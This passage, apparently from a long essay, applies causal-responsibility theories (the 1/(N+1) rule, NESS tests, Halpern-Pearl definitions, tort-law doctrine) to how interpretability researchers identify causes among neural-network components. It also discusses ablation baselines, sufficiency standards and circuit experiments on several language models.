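Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, note that group outcomes are often overdetermined, which makes it hard for counterfactual theories to assign responsibility for them. Two earlier papers tested whether people's judgments follow the 1/(N + 1) rule.

In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Spreading the blame* (2010), 69 participants each played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, all four players counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, which the participant saw for 12 seconds. The participant then learned each player's error and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. For one group of participants, the team lost if the four errors added up to more than 6, which resembles the case of the eleven heads. For another group,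 the team lost if any error was greater than 2. For the rest, the team won if at least one player was exactly right.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared participants' ratings with three models. A model based only on the size of a player's error had a median correlation of 0.42 with the ratings. A but-for model, which holds a player responsible only if that player alone could have changed the result, reached 0.46. The 1/(N + 1) rule reached 0.61 and was the best model for 52 of the 69 participants, while the error-size model was best for the other 17. Ratings also rose gradually with the size of the error even when only a cutoff mattered, so the researchers suggest that a version of the 1/(N + 1) rule weighted by error size might do better.

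All four players had the same role in that game, so participants may have divided responsibility among those who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, gave team members different roles. In their first experiment, 83 students read about four chefs on a cooking show. The team needed the main course, the dessert and at least one of the two starters to succeed. When all four chefs failed, participants gave one of the starter chefs an average blame of 5.55 on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.46 when the other starter chef succeeded, and 5.43 when the main-course chef succeeded instead. Three chefs failed in both cases, so dividing the blame equally can't explain the difference.

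The 1/(N + 1) rule correctly predicts that blame is higher in the second case than in the first. It also predicts that the main-course chef's success raises the starter chef's blame above the level when everyone failed, which didn't happen. A second experiment, with 61 students and a clicking game, had the same pattern. Blame did rise, from 5.75 to 6.95 out of 10, once two other players' successes meant that the player could have won the game for the team.

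When all four chefs failed, N was 2 for each of them, yet participants blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways in which each chef could have become decisive. The dessert chef becomes decisive if the main course and either of the two starters succeed, which gives two paths. A starter chef has only one path, because the main course and the dessert must both succeed. If a person has k paths that require n₁, n₂, … , nₖ changes, their revised model sets

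N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ)

and still assigns a responsibility of 1/(N + 1). They tested it on 40 participants with a team that needed player D and either player C or both A and B. When everyone failed, the original rule gave C and D 1/2 each, while the revised one raised D to 0.6. Participants gave D an average of 19.25 out of 20 and C 15.35. But they blamed C less when B succeeded (11.87), which neither model predicted.

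The revised formula fits judgments about teams of four, but it is not much use for grading components of highly redundant networks. In the case of the eleven heads, head 1 becomes critical when any five of the other ten are off, so it has 252 paths of five changes each. N is then 5/252, or about 0.02, and the responsibility of head 1 is about 0.98. Every head would appear almost as responsible as a but-for cause.

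The experiments support the idea that people think of causation in degrees and consider situations other than the actual one. They are weaker evidence about how researchers should grade causes in a network, because participants in the later study were assigning blame for failure. Even an accurate model of their judgments might reflect habits that researchers have no reason to copy.

### Trivial contributions in tort law

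Courts must also decide how to treat very small contributions. The approach has changed across the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarize US common law and influence US courts. Under the first Restatement, from 1934, negligent conduct was a legal cause only if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Its list of relevant considerations, which Wright reproduces, included the number of other contributing factors and the extent of their effects. The size of a contribution was therefore part of the test for causation, as it is when interpretability researchers keep only components whose effects exceed a cutoff.

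Wright objects that the phrase merges the factual question of contribution with the question of how far legal responsibility should extend. A court that calls a small contribution insubstantial may seem to make a factual finding when it has really decided that liability would be unfair.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, treats factual cause and "scope of liability" in separate chapters. Section 26 adopts the but-for test for factual cause, and section 27 supplements it for multiple sufficient causes. According to Sebok's summary of section 27 in *Damages*, a wrongful act can still be a cause in fact when a second sufficient cause operates at the same time. Under section 36 of the final text, published in 2010, harm falls outside the scope of a person's liability if their negligent conduct made only a trivial contribution to a set of conditions that caused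 the harm under section 27. The trivial contribution is still a factual cause. The exception covers only causes under section 27, so it doesn't protect someone whose small contribution passes the but-for test.

The lawyer Tory Weigand defends the but-for test and urges restraint in replacing it with the substantial-factor test when a harm has several causes. A supporter of the but-for test can also object that the NESS test admits too many causes, because conduct can pass it while being neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Each of the eleven heads passes this way, as does each of the five people who poisoned the coffee. Anyone who thinks the poisoners caused the death has to reject the objection in this form. The objection is more persuasive against a component that contributes a millionth of a unit, and section 36 limits liability in such cases.

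The highest court in Massachusetts largely followed the Third Restatement in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). According to the opinion on FindLaw, the court found the substantial-factor test unnecessarily confusing and stopped using it, even in cases with multiple sufficient causes. But the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) described the theory of multiple sufficient causes as seldom used and reported that the American Law Institute was facing calls to abandon it.

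An asbestos case shows what can happen when a court doesn't separate the questions. Timothy Bostic died at 40 of mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos. He had inhaled fibers from drywall compound, his father's work clothes, two summer jobs, car repairs and the ordinary air. A jury assigned 75% of the liability to Georgia-Pacific, which made some of the drywall compound, but in 2014 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled the evidence of causation insufficient. Gold argues in *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine* (2015) that the decision contradicts the principle that an act can cause harm by combining with other people's acts. He adds that someone could favor protecting the makers of such products from liability and still reject the court's reasoning about causation.

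No method can determine which fibers started a cancer like Bostic's, but a researcher can measure, at least approximately, how much each network component contributes to a margin. This limits how far Wright's answer applies to networks. The size of a contribution is as much a matter of fact as whether the component is a NESS element, while the decision to ignore contributions below a certain size depends on the researcher's purposes. Wright's distinction is therefore a good reason not to build a cutoff into the definition of a cause, but not a reason to avoid measuring size.

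### Does a grade replace the yes-or-no test?

Degree of responsibility can't replace the test, because it is 0 exactly when a component is not a cause. Calculating it requires choosing a definition of cause first, so disagreements between definitions carry over into the scores. In the 5-2-1 example with a silent head that could add 3, the component that contributes 2 has a degree of 1/4 under Original HP, since it takes three changes to make the token depend on it. Under Updated HP, its degree is 0 if components can only be on or off, but 1/2 if a researcher can turn the 5 down to 2, because one change is then enough. Since the score depends on which changes are allowed, it can't be used to decide which ones to allow.

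If all contributions are positive, a component's Shapley value is above zero exactly when the component is a NESS element, even though the value isn't defined in terms of causes. A component gets the credit in an order only if the components before it add up to at least T − w but less than T. It is a NESS element if some subset of the other components has a sum in that range. When such a subset exists, the component gets the credit in any order that begins with the subset's members and continues with the component. The fraction of subsets that a component completes is also above zero exactly when the component is a NESS element. Someone who prefers these graded scores has no reason to reject the NESS test, since its verdicts follow from them.

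A component's contribution to the margin doesn't depend on the test in this way. In the original 5-2-1 example, the component that contributes 2 supplies a quarter of the support, even though no sufficient set needs it when components are only on or off. A researcher can report that figure without deciding whether the component was a cause. But the figure explains only the size of the margin. It would be the same whether the token required a total of 1 or 8, so a researcher can't determine what caused the token from contributions alone.

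In a large network, the yes-or-no answer does little more than separate components that supported the token from those that didn't. The most useful grade depends on the researcher's goal. N is more useful for changing the output by ablation, because it gives the number of other components to remove along with the candidate. Contributions to the margin are more informative for comparing the strength of two components, since N can be almost identical for both.

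## What "sufficient" means when the other components are still running

When we call six of the eleven heads sufficient for the token, we leave the other five out of the set without switching them off. They still add to the margin, so the claim needs an assumption about what they are doing. This assumption mattered little when each head could only be on or off, because a head outside the set could then only help. Real components can also oppose a token, and their activations take many values, so the assumption can decide whether a component counts as a cause.

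Someone applying the test can keep the outside components at their actual values, replace those values with reference values, or require the token to appear whatever values the components take.

### Keeping the actual values

If everything outside the set runs as it did on the original prompt, heads 1 to 6 are sufficient, since the margin is 5.5. To check whether head 1 is necessary to this set, we take it out of the set. It then joins the components that keep their actual values, so it stays on and the margin is still 5.5. Heads 2 to 6 are therefore also sufficient, and so is a set with no heads, which means that no head is necessary to any set.

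Beckers shows that, on this reading, nothing can be a cause in any causal model. The reading requires the outcome to occur when we set the candidate and the rest of the set to their actual values, and not to occur when we set only the rest. Both interventions give variables the values they already had, so both reproduce the original run, in which the outcome occurred, and the second requirement always fails.

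One solution is to adopt what Beckers calls the contrastive reading of "necessary", on which a candidate is necessary if giving it some other value makes the set insufficient. A researcher then has to switch head 1 off instead of leaving it out of the set. The margin falls to 4.5 and the token does not change, so head 1 is still not a cause, but any six heads together are. Beckers proves that this version of the test is equivalent to Modified HP. He considers the equivalence a stronger argument for Modified HP than Halpern's examples, since Original and Updated HP match none of the twelve versions of NESS that he constructs.

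With the other heads at their actual values, the NESS test still doesn't identify single heads as causes. The causes are the same 462 groups of six heads as on the groups-only view.

### Allowing any value

Wright's account of causal laws supports a stricter assumption. In a passage that Beckers quotes, Wright describes a causal law as holding "regardless of the state of any other conditions." Beckers calls a set directly sufficient if the outcome follows no matter what values all the other variables take. When each head can only be on or off, any six heads that are on are directly sufficient, because the worst case is that the other five are off.

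Suppose instead that each head can contribute anything from −1 to 1. In the worst case, every head outside the set contributes −1, and a set of k heads leaves a margin of

k − (11 − k) − 5.5 = 2k − 16.5

This is above zero only if k is at least nine. If the heads can go as low as −5, all eleven have to be in the set.

Head 1 is a necessary element of a sufficient set in each of these cases, but other components can become necessary too. If a twelfth head contributes nothing on this prompt but could subtract 10, even the other eleven heads together are no longer sufficient, because the margin could fall to −4.5. A sufficient set must then include the twelfth head's contribution of zero, which makes that contribution a cause of the token. If activations have no limits, the set must include every component that feeds into the score, so they are all causes.

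Researchers who explain classifier decisions have a similar problem with sets of input features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that the complete input is always sufficient for its own classification, but that a useful explanation has to be much smaller. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that critics often find strict sufficiency too demanding.

Opposing components cause a stranger problem. Suppose three components contribute 5, 2 and −1, and the threshold is 4. The total is 6, so the token appears despite the third component. The first two components can each be on or off, and the third can range from −5 to 5.

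| Components held at their actual values | Lowest possible total | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 5 and 2 | 2 | No |
| 5 and −1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 and −1 | 1 | No |
| All three | 6 | Yes |

The components that contributed 5 and −1 are each necessary to a sufficient set, but the component that contributed 2 is not. Under the NESS test, the −1 component is therefore a cause of the token even though it opposed it, and the 2 component, which supported the token, is not.

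The but-for test gives the same answer for the opposing component. If it had contributed −5 while the others ran normally, the total would have been 2 and the token would not have appeared. The component's weak opposition explains why the token still appeared, but it would be odd to say that the component helped to produce it. The verdict depends on whether −5 is a reasonable value to compare with. Compared with zero, the component lowered the total from 7 to 6, so it is not a cause.

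Modified HP also agrees about all three components, as it does whenever no component affects another. Suppose a candidate is necessary to a directly sufficient set. Changing only the components outside the set cannot remove the token, but some change to them and the candidate together can. The smallest group of these components whose change removes the token must include the candidate, so the candidate is part of a cause under Modified HP. The argument also works in reverse. In a single layer, then, keeping the actual values (with the contrastive reading) and allowing any value pick out the same components, provided that the permitted values are the same, but they differ over whether a component is a cause or only part of one.

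### Using reference values

Most interpretability experiments keep the actual activations of a set of components and replace those of all other components with reference values. The set is then sufficient if the model still outputs the token.

For components in a single layer, this changes the subset-sum rule in a simple way. Let component i contribute aᵢ on the prompt and rᵢ at its reference value. The total for a set S is the sum of all the reference contributions, plus aᵢ − rᵢ for each member of S. The set is sufficient if

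sum of (aᵢ − rᵢ) over S ≥ T − (sum of all rᵢ)

The relevant quantity is therefore how far a component's contribution exceeds its reference level. A component at or below that level can never be a NESS element. The following table applies this rule to the eleven heads.

| Contribution of a replaced head | Heads needed for a sufficient set | Is head 1 a NESS element? |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 11 | Yes |
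| −1 | 9 | Yes |
| 0 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | No |
| 1 (the actual value) | 0 | No |

In the last row, everything keeps its actual value. Allowing any value has the same effect as setting each outside head to its lowest possible value. A reference value of 0.6 is enough to make all the heads irrelevant, because eleven heads at that value still add up to 6.6.

A set can also seem sufficient only because the researcher has set the opposing components to their reference value. Suppose three components contribute 5, 2 and −3, again with a threshold of 4. With a reference value of zero, the 5 is sufficient by itself. Adding the −3 lowers the total to 2, which isn't sufficient, and adding the 2 raises it to 4, which is. The 2 is a NESS element because it offsets enough of the −3 for the full set to reach the threshold, although no minimal sufficient set contains it. A researcher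 who looked only for the smallest circuit would report the 5 and miss the 2, without which the model would not have produced the token.

### What counts as absence

Choosing a reference value means deciding what counts as a component being absent. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices by separating two effects of ablation. Deletion removes information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals it never encountered in training. Either effect can lower performance.

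*Zero ablation* represents a component's absence by setting its output to zero. This suits learned features, but when an attention head is always active, later layers may respond to a zero in ways unrelated to the head's normal role.

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt but keeps the component's constant contribution. If the eleven heads are active on 40% of the prompts, each has a reference contribution of 0.4 and is a NESS element, but if they are active on every prompt, each has a reference contribution of 1 and none is a NESS element. The average may also be a value the model never produces, as in Mueller's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle around their average.

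*Resample ablation* replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another prompt chosen at random. The component does take each of these values, but a set may be sufficient on some draws and not on others. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) call a set of input features probabilistically sufficient if fixing those features keeps the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability. Suppose that each head outside the set has an independent 50% chance of being on. Five heads then produce the token 98.4% of the time and four produce it 93.8% of the time, so five heads are enough for a 95% standard and four for a 90% standard. If the outside heads always switch on and off together, either set succeeds only half the time. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to draw each replacement value from a separate prompt or take them all from the same one.

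*Counterfactual ablation* is activation patching with a prompt that differs from the original in a specific way, such as having different names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because it sets components only to values they would actually take. They acknowledge that the choice of the other prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the correct name. Li and Janson add that the replacement values may still carry useful information, since the two prompts have so much in common.

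*Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson propose, replaces the activation with the constant that best preserves the model's original predictions over the task. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, and choosing the best one minimizes spoofing. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", the loss from optimal ablation for the median component of GPT-2 small was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the other methods measure.

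That is a good reason to use optimal ablation to estimate how much the model relies on a component's information, but it is less clearly the right choice for the NESS test. If a head supports the same token on every prompt in the task, the best constant may provide the same support, and the test then won't identify the head as a cause. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether "absent" means that the head carries no information about the prompt or that it adds nothing to the score.

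Graded measures can be less sensitive to this choice. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit by its faithfulness, the proportion of the gap in margin between the fully ablated model and the intact one that the circuit recovers. If m(C) is the margin with only the circuit C left intact, m(∅) the margin with everything ablated, and m(N) the margin of the whole network, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

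In the example with eleven equal heads, any set of k heads has a faithfulness of k/11 for any reference value that differs from the actual one. Six heads recover 6/11 of the gap whether six are too few for the token, just enough or more than enough. This holds because the heads are equal and their contributions add up, so it would not hold exactly in a real network.

### Components many layers before the output

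In a deep network, the components outside a set include those through which the set acts. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, illustrates the problem with a loan application. The bank approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and an applicant's savings equal 30% of their income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, which is enough for the loan. But if the bank tells them that their income and deposit are sufficient, they may decide to spend 20,000 of their savings, and the bank will then turn them down.

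Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency, which differ in what may happen to the other variables:

- **Weak sufficiency:** the outcome follows if nobody intervenes on any other variable. The income and deposit are weakly sufficient for the loan.
- **Direct sufficiency:** the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. The income and deposit are not directly sufficient, because the savings could change.
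- **Strong sufficiency:** the outcome follows if nobody interferes with a named network of intermediate variables, whatever values the rest take. The income and deposit are strongly sufficient along the network that consists of the savings and the loan.

Direct sufficiency doesn't suit components far from the output. If an early head acts only by making a later head fire, allowing the later head to take any value removes the early head's influence. Beckers proves that, under this definition, only variables that appear in the outcome's equation can be causes. An early head in a transformer also writes to the residual stream, so it may affect the score directly, but direct sufficiency excludes its effects through later heads.

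Weak sufficiency can count something as a cause when it isn't one. In the two-rock case, Billy's throw is weakly sufficient for the bottle to break, since the bottle breaks whenever he throws, whether or not Suzy's rock gets there first. Beckers shows that a definition requiring weak sufficiency in every situation the model allows counts his throw as a cause.

Strong sufficiency fits best because it allows an early head to act through its normal pathway while other components vary. Billy's throw fails this test because it doesn't guarantee that his rock hits the bottle. But the set has to determine the value of every variable in the pathway, and nearly every component writes to the residual stream. If the pathway includes the exact state of that stream, the set has to include almost all of them. For the eleven heads, we can again use an intermediate variable that indicates only whether the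 total reached the threshold. Six heads are then strongly sufficient if the others can only be on or off.

Even with strong sufficiency, whether something counts as a cause can depend on how we define "necessary." In a standard example, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the two tracks meet again before the station. The flip is strongly sufficient for the train's arrival and the empty set isn't, so the flip is a cause if we test necessity by removing it from the set. On the contrastive reading, which Beckers prefers, the flip is not a cause if leaving the switch alone would also have been strongly sufficient along the same pathway, as it would be when a single variable records which track the train takes. By contrast, an attention head that decides which of two later heads produces a token is a cause on this reading if each later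 head has its own variable, even though the token would have appeared either way. This is because the deciding head's other value would work through a later head that isn't in the original pathway.

### Why dependence need not carry along a chain

Even when each layer depends on the one before it, the output may not depend on an early component, as Mueller explains. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would not have been in danger.

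Mueller gives two conditions from Halpern that guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every causal path from A to C must go through B. He thinks neither is likely to hold for neurons or heads, because many components usually influence B at once and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the number of layers. All the information does have to pass through the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, but that is too large a unit to interpret easily.

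The example of the eleven heads shows that a bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee that dependence carries through it. The total depends on head 1, because without that head it would have been 10 instead of 11. The token depends on the total, because a total of 5 would have produced the rival. Every path from head 1 to the token goes through the total, but the token doesn't depend on head 1, because removing one head doesn't lower the total enough to change the token.

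Strong sufficiency is transitive, since each set in a chain guarantees the next. The NESS definition that Beckers bases on Wright's work also makes causation transitive, so it counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. His Counterfactual NESS definition does not count it as one, because without the boulder the hiker would have survived by a shorter path.

An output can depend on one component, and that component on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one. This affects which components researchers include in a circuit. Marks and colleagues found a circuit that a small language model, Pythia 70M, uses to continue numbered lists. One feature, in layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained where that feature came from. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer,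 and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. He recommends keeping some components that affect only other components, and treating each link in a circuit as a claim about the two components it connects, which may not extend to the output. Keeping all such components would make the circuit unreadable, since his search also found features for numbered citations.

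### Circuits proved sufficient over a range of values

A researcher can choose a limited range of values for the other components, wider than a single reference value but narrower than every possible value, and prove that a circuit works throughout it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this for small image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They choose a continuous region of inputs, and their range is all the activations that the components outside the circuit take on inputs in that region. The circuit passes if, for each image in a reference set, its output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's output for all of those activations.

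Checking examples can't establish this, since the region contains infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join a copy of the circuit to the full network and feed the network's activations into the places the circuit leaves out. They then use a neural network verifier to try to prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than the permitted amount.

They also tested circuits that they had found with ordinary zero and mean ablation, using the same standard.

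| Image dataset | Zero-ablation circuits that passed | Mean-ablation circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% |

The circuits from the new method all passed, because the method removes a component only if it can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the standard. They were about the same size as the others, averaging 65.6 filters on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.1 for zero ablation. So a circuit that is sufficient with one reference value is often not sufficient with nearby values, but this can be fixed without making the circuit much larger. The new method is much slower, taking about an hour and a half on CIFAR-10 instead of a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models.

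Hadad and colleagues call a standard of sufficiency monotonic if adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Zero ablation isn't monotonic, as the example with contributions of 5, 2 and −3 shows. Hadad and colleagues prove that their own standard is monotonic under three conditions: it also covers a range of inputs to the circuit itself, the range for the outside components is at least as wide, and activations that can occur separately can also occur together in any combination. The last condition is demanding, because a network's activations are often correlated. When all three hold, every NESS element belongs to some minimal sufficient circuit, so a search for minimal circuits can in principle find every such element.

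Under a monotonic standard, the smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. With a reference value of zero, any six of the eleven heads form a blocking set, so a set needs at least six heads to overlap with all of them. If replaced heads contribute −1, any three heads form a blocking set, so the smallest sufficient set has nine heads, as in the earlier table.

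A proof of sufficiency holds only over the range it covers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. That guarantee makes the circuit a more stable finding, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network behaves differently.

### Which assumption does each position need?

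The view that only groups are causes requires the least from a researcher, who has to supply only the values that replace the group's activations. The network computes everything else. If Wright's test leaves the other components at their actual values, it finds no causes or, on the contrastive reading, only groups. To count head 1 as a cause by itself, the test needs either a range of values or a reference value for those components.

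The updated HP definition lets a researcher choose a different contingency for each candidate, so it doesn't require a single convention for the whole network. Among the graded measures, the Shapley value needs a reference value for every component to define what switching that component off means. The degree of responsibility has the same requirements as the definition of cause it uses.

The network determines the actual activations and how they would change under any intervention, but it doesn't determine which assumption is right. It may also limit the range of possible activations, since some kinds of neuron can't have an activation below zero. Li and Janson make the strongest case for a standard choice by arguing that optimal ablation is in a certain sense canonical, but the best constant still depends on which prompts a researcher includes in the task and how they measure the loss.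 Similarly, the values a head takes on real text are facts about the network, but someone has to choose the text.

Researchers can justify their choice of reference values by the question they want to answer. To explain why a model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", it makes sense to take reference values from prompts where "John" is correct. To explain why it wrote a name at all, they need prompts that don't call for a name. A head that is active whenever the model is about to write a name could be a cause in the second comparison but not the first.

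## What experiments on subsets and backup components show

In its 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*, the interpretability company Goodfire described an experiment on the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

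The 18 neurons are a blocking set because replacing them together changes the output. But Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Goodfire didn't report how it chose the number 18, what it replaced the neurons' activations with, or whether fewer neurons would have been enough. Without these details, nobody can tell how closely the group resembles the eleven heads.

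Researchers disagree about how common that kind of redundancy is. Yetman calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, while Mueller thought in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in its strict form in a large language model. No published study appears to apply the NESS test by name to the components of a network, so the test has to be applied to results from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes. The closest experiments are those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who used Halpern's idea of holding some components at their actual values while replacing others.

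### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz studied groups of twelve neurons, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Six neurons in each group had the largest measured effects. The other six ranked next by estimated effect, so a group could include neurons that do little alone. Yavuz replaced activations only at the last token of the prompt and measured the margin between the correct answer and a named alternative.

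In the first study, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the twelve neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The sum of the neurons' separate effects explained 99% of the variation between subsets. On ten new questions, zeroing the same twelve neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

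Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons' activations carried information about a particular question, although the results above suggest that the neurons helped the model recall the right city. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5, and the model depended on this constant signal.

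Even with zero as the reference value, no subset of the twelve neurons removed half of the margin, so the twelve don't contain a blocking set. They could still be NESS elements, since each might complete a sufficient set together with neurons outside the group. When the reference values come from other questions, the twelve contribute almost nothing above their reference level, so there is almost nothing to count in the test. Their role is like that of oxygen in a house fire. Oxygen is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, but it doesn't explain why this house burned and the one next door didn't.

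### Questions that take two steps

Yavuz's second study is closer to Goodfire's experiment. Yavuz wrote 20 questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model must identify first Simba and then Scar, and gave them to three models with between one and two billion parameters. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

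The replacement activations came from the same model answering only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as changed if "Simba" then scores higher than "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers changed by patching all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest subset that changes each answer | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
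| Questions with two minimal subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Variation explained by adding up separate effects | 90% | 89% | 84% |

Patching twelve random neurons never changed an answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

In 20 of the 28 cases where patching the full group changed the answer, the smallest subset that changed it had at least two neurons. No single neuron in those groups is a but-for cause, but several together are, as with the eleven heads. In the other eight cases, patching one neuron was enough.

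As with the heads, the effects of these neurons roughly add up. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects, although rounding could have hidden small differences. The main departure from additivity was that a subset's joint effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects.

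The subsets that share no neuron are closer to a sign of low redundancy than of high redundancy. A chain breaks if any link is cut, so each link is a blocking set, but the links are not redundant. The eleven heads don't contain two separate blocking sets, because each set needs six heads and two would need twelve. If the rest of the model favored the rival by 8.5 instead of 5.5, any three heads would be a blocking set, and the eleven would contain three separate ones. The token would then need nine heads instead of six, so there would be less redundancy.

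The same arithmetic predicts that separate blocking sets will be common when the margin is small. Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. These results are only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at the results for the Qwen model, and the questions with small margins may have differed in other ways.

The study's only author describes the results as pilot-scale. The largest model in the study has about a twentieth as many parameters as the one Goodfire tested. A subset is minimal only among the twelve preselected neurons. The selection favored neurons with an effect of their own, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. The groups do seem specific to their questions. Patching a group removed 152% to 189% of the typical margin on the question it came from, but only 9% to 18%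 on other questions.

### From blocking sets to NESS elements

Yavuz calls some of these neuron groups sufficient, meaning that replacing their activations is enough to change the answer, whereas a sufficient set in Wright's sense guarantees the answer the model actually gave. A minimal blocking set can still identify NESS elements despite this difference.

In the Qwen model, some minimal blocking sets for the Lion King question have four neurons. Patching any three of the four leaves "Scar" ahead, but patching all four puts "Simba" ahead. If the patched activations are the reference values, each of the four neurons is therefore a NESS element, because it completes a sufficient set with the components outside the four. This holds even if some components oppose the answer. Yavuz's data include every run needed to check this result.

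The inference assumes that every component left alone keeps its actual activation. A main head and its silent backup form a minimal blocking set, but the backup is not a NESS element. With the main head removed, the model still outputs the token only if the backup switches on. In Yavuz's experiments, later layers also recomputed their activations after each replacement. Some may have compensated, which could be why replacing a subset had less effect than the sum of its components' individual effects.

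The patched activations weaken the inference further because they come from a run in which the model was about to answer "Simba". Suppose a neuron adds nothing to the margin on the original question but would subtract 2 if patched with its value from the "Simba" run. It can then belong to a minimal blocking set. By the argument above, its contribution of zero is then a cause of "Scar", although the neuron did nothing to support that answer.

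Patching pushed the three models toward the new answer, typically raising the score of answers like "Simba" by 4.1 and lowering the score of answers like "Scar" by 3.7. Yavuz also chose a separate group of twelve neurons for their effect when set to zero. In the Qwen model, zeroing that group left the answer to the Lion King question as "Scar".

However, patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question removed 85% to 92% of the typical margin. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original answer, although the typical answer would not have changed. The results are reasonable evidence about why a model answered "Scar" rather than "Simba", but weaker evidence about which neurons supported "Scar".

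### Different circuits for the same task

A more direct way to look for sufficient sets is to find circuits that can do a task with the rest of the model switched off. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The model has about 32,500 edges. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

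On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges each chose correctly on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges. Twenty searches produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. On the other tasks tested, the edges shared by a pair of circuits made up between 5% and 11% of all the edges in the pair.

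Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads. If so, this is a stronger kind of overdetermination than in the example of the eleven heads, which can't be divided into two separate sufficient groups.

However, their own results count against comparing the circuits to two rocks hitting a bottle. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though most of the other circuit remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or each circuit may work only when the rest of the model is disabled. The search also favored circuits whose removal lowers accuracy in this way.

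It is also hard to treat the circuits as sufficient sets in Wright's sense because Halpern's statement of the NESS test requires every event in the set to have actually occurred. With 96% of the edges set to zero, the components in a circuit compute new activations, which may differ from the ones they had on the same prompt in the full model, so the full model may not do the task the way the circuit does it alone.

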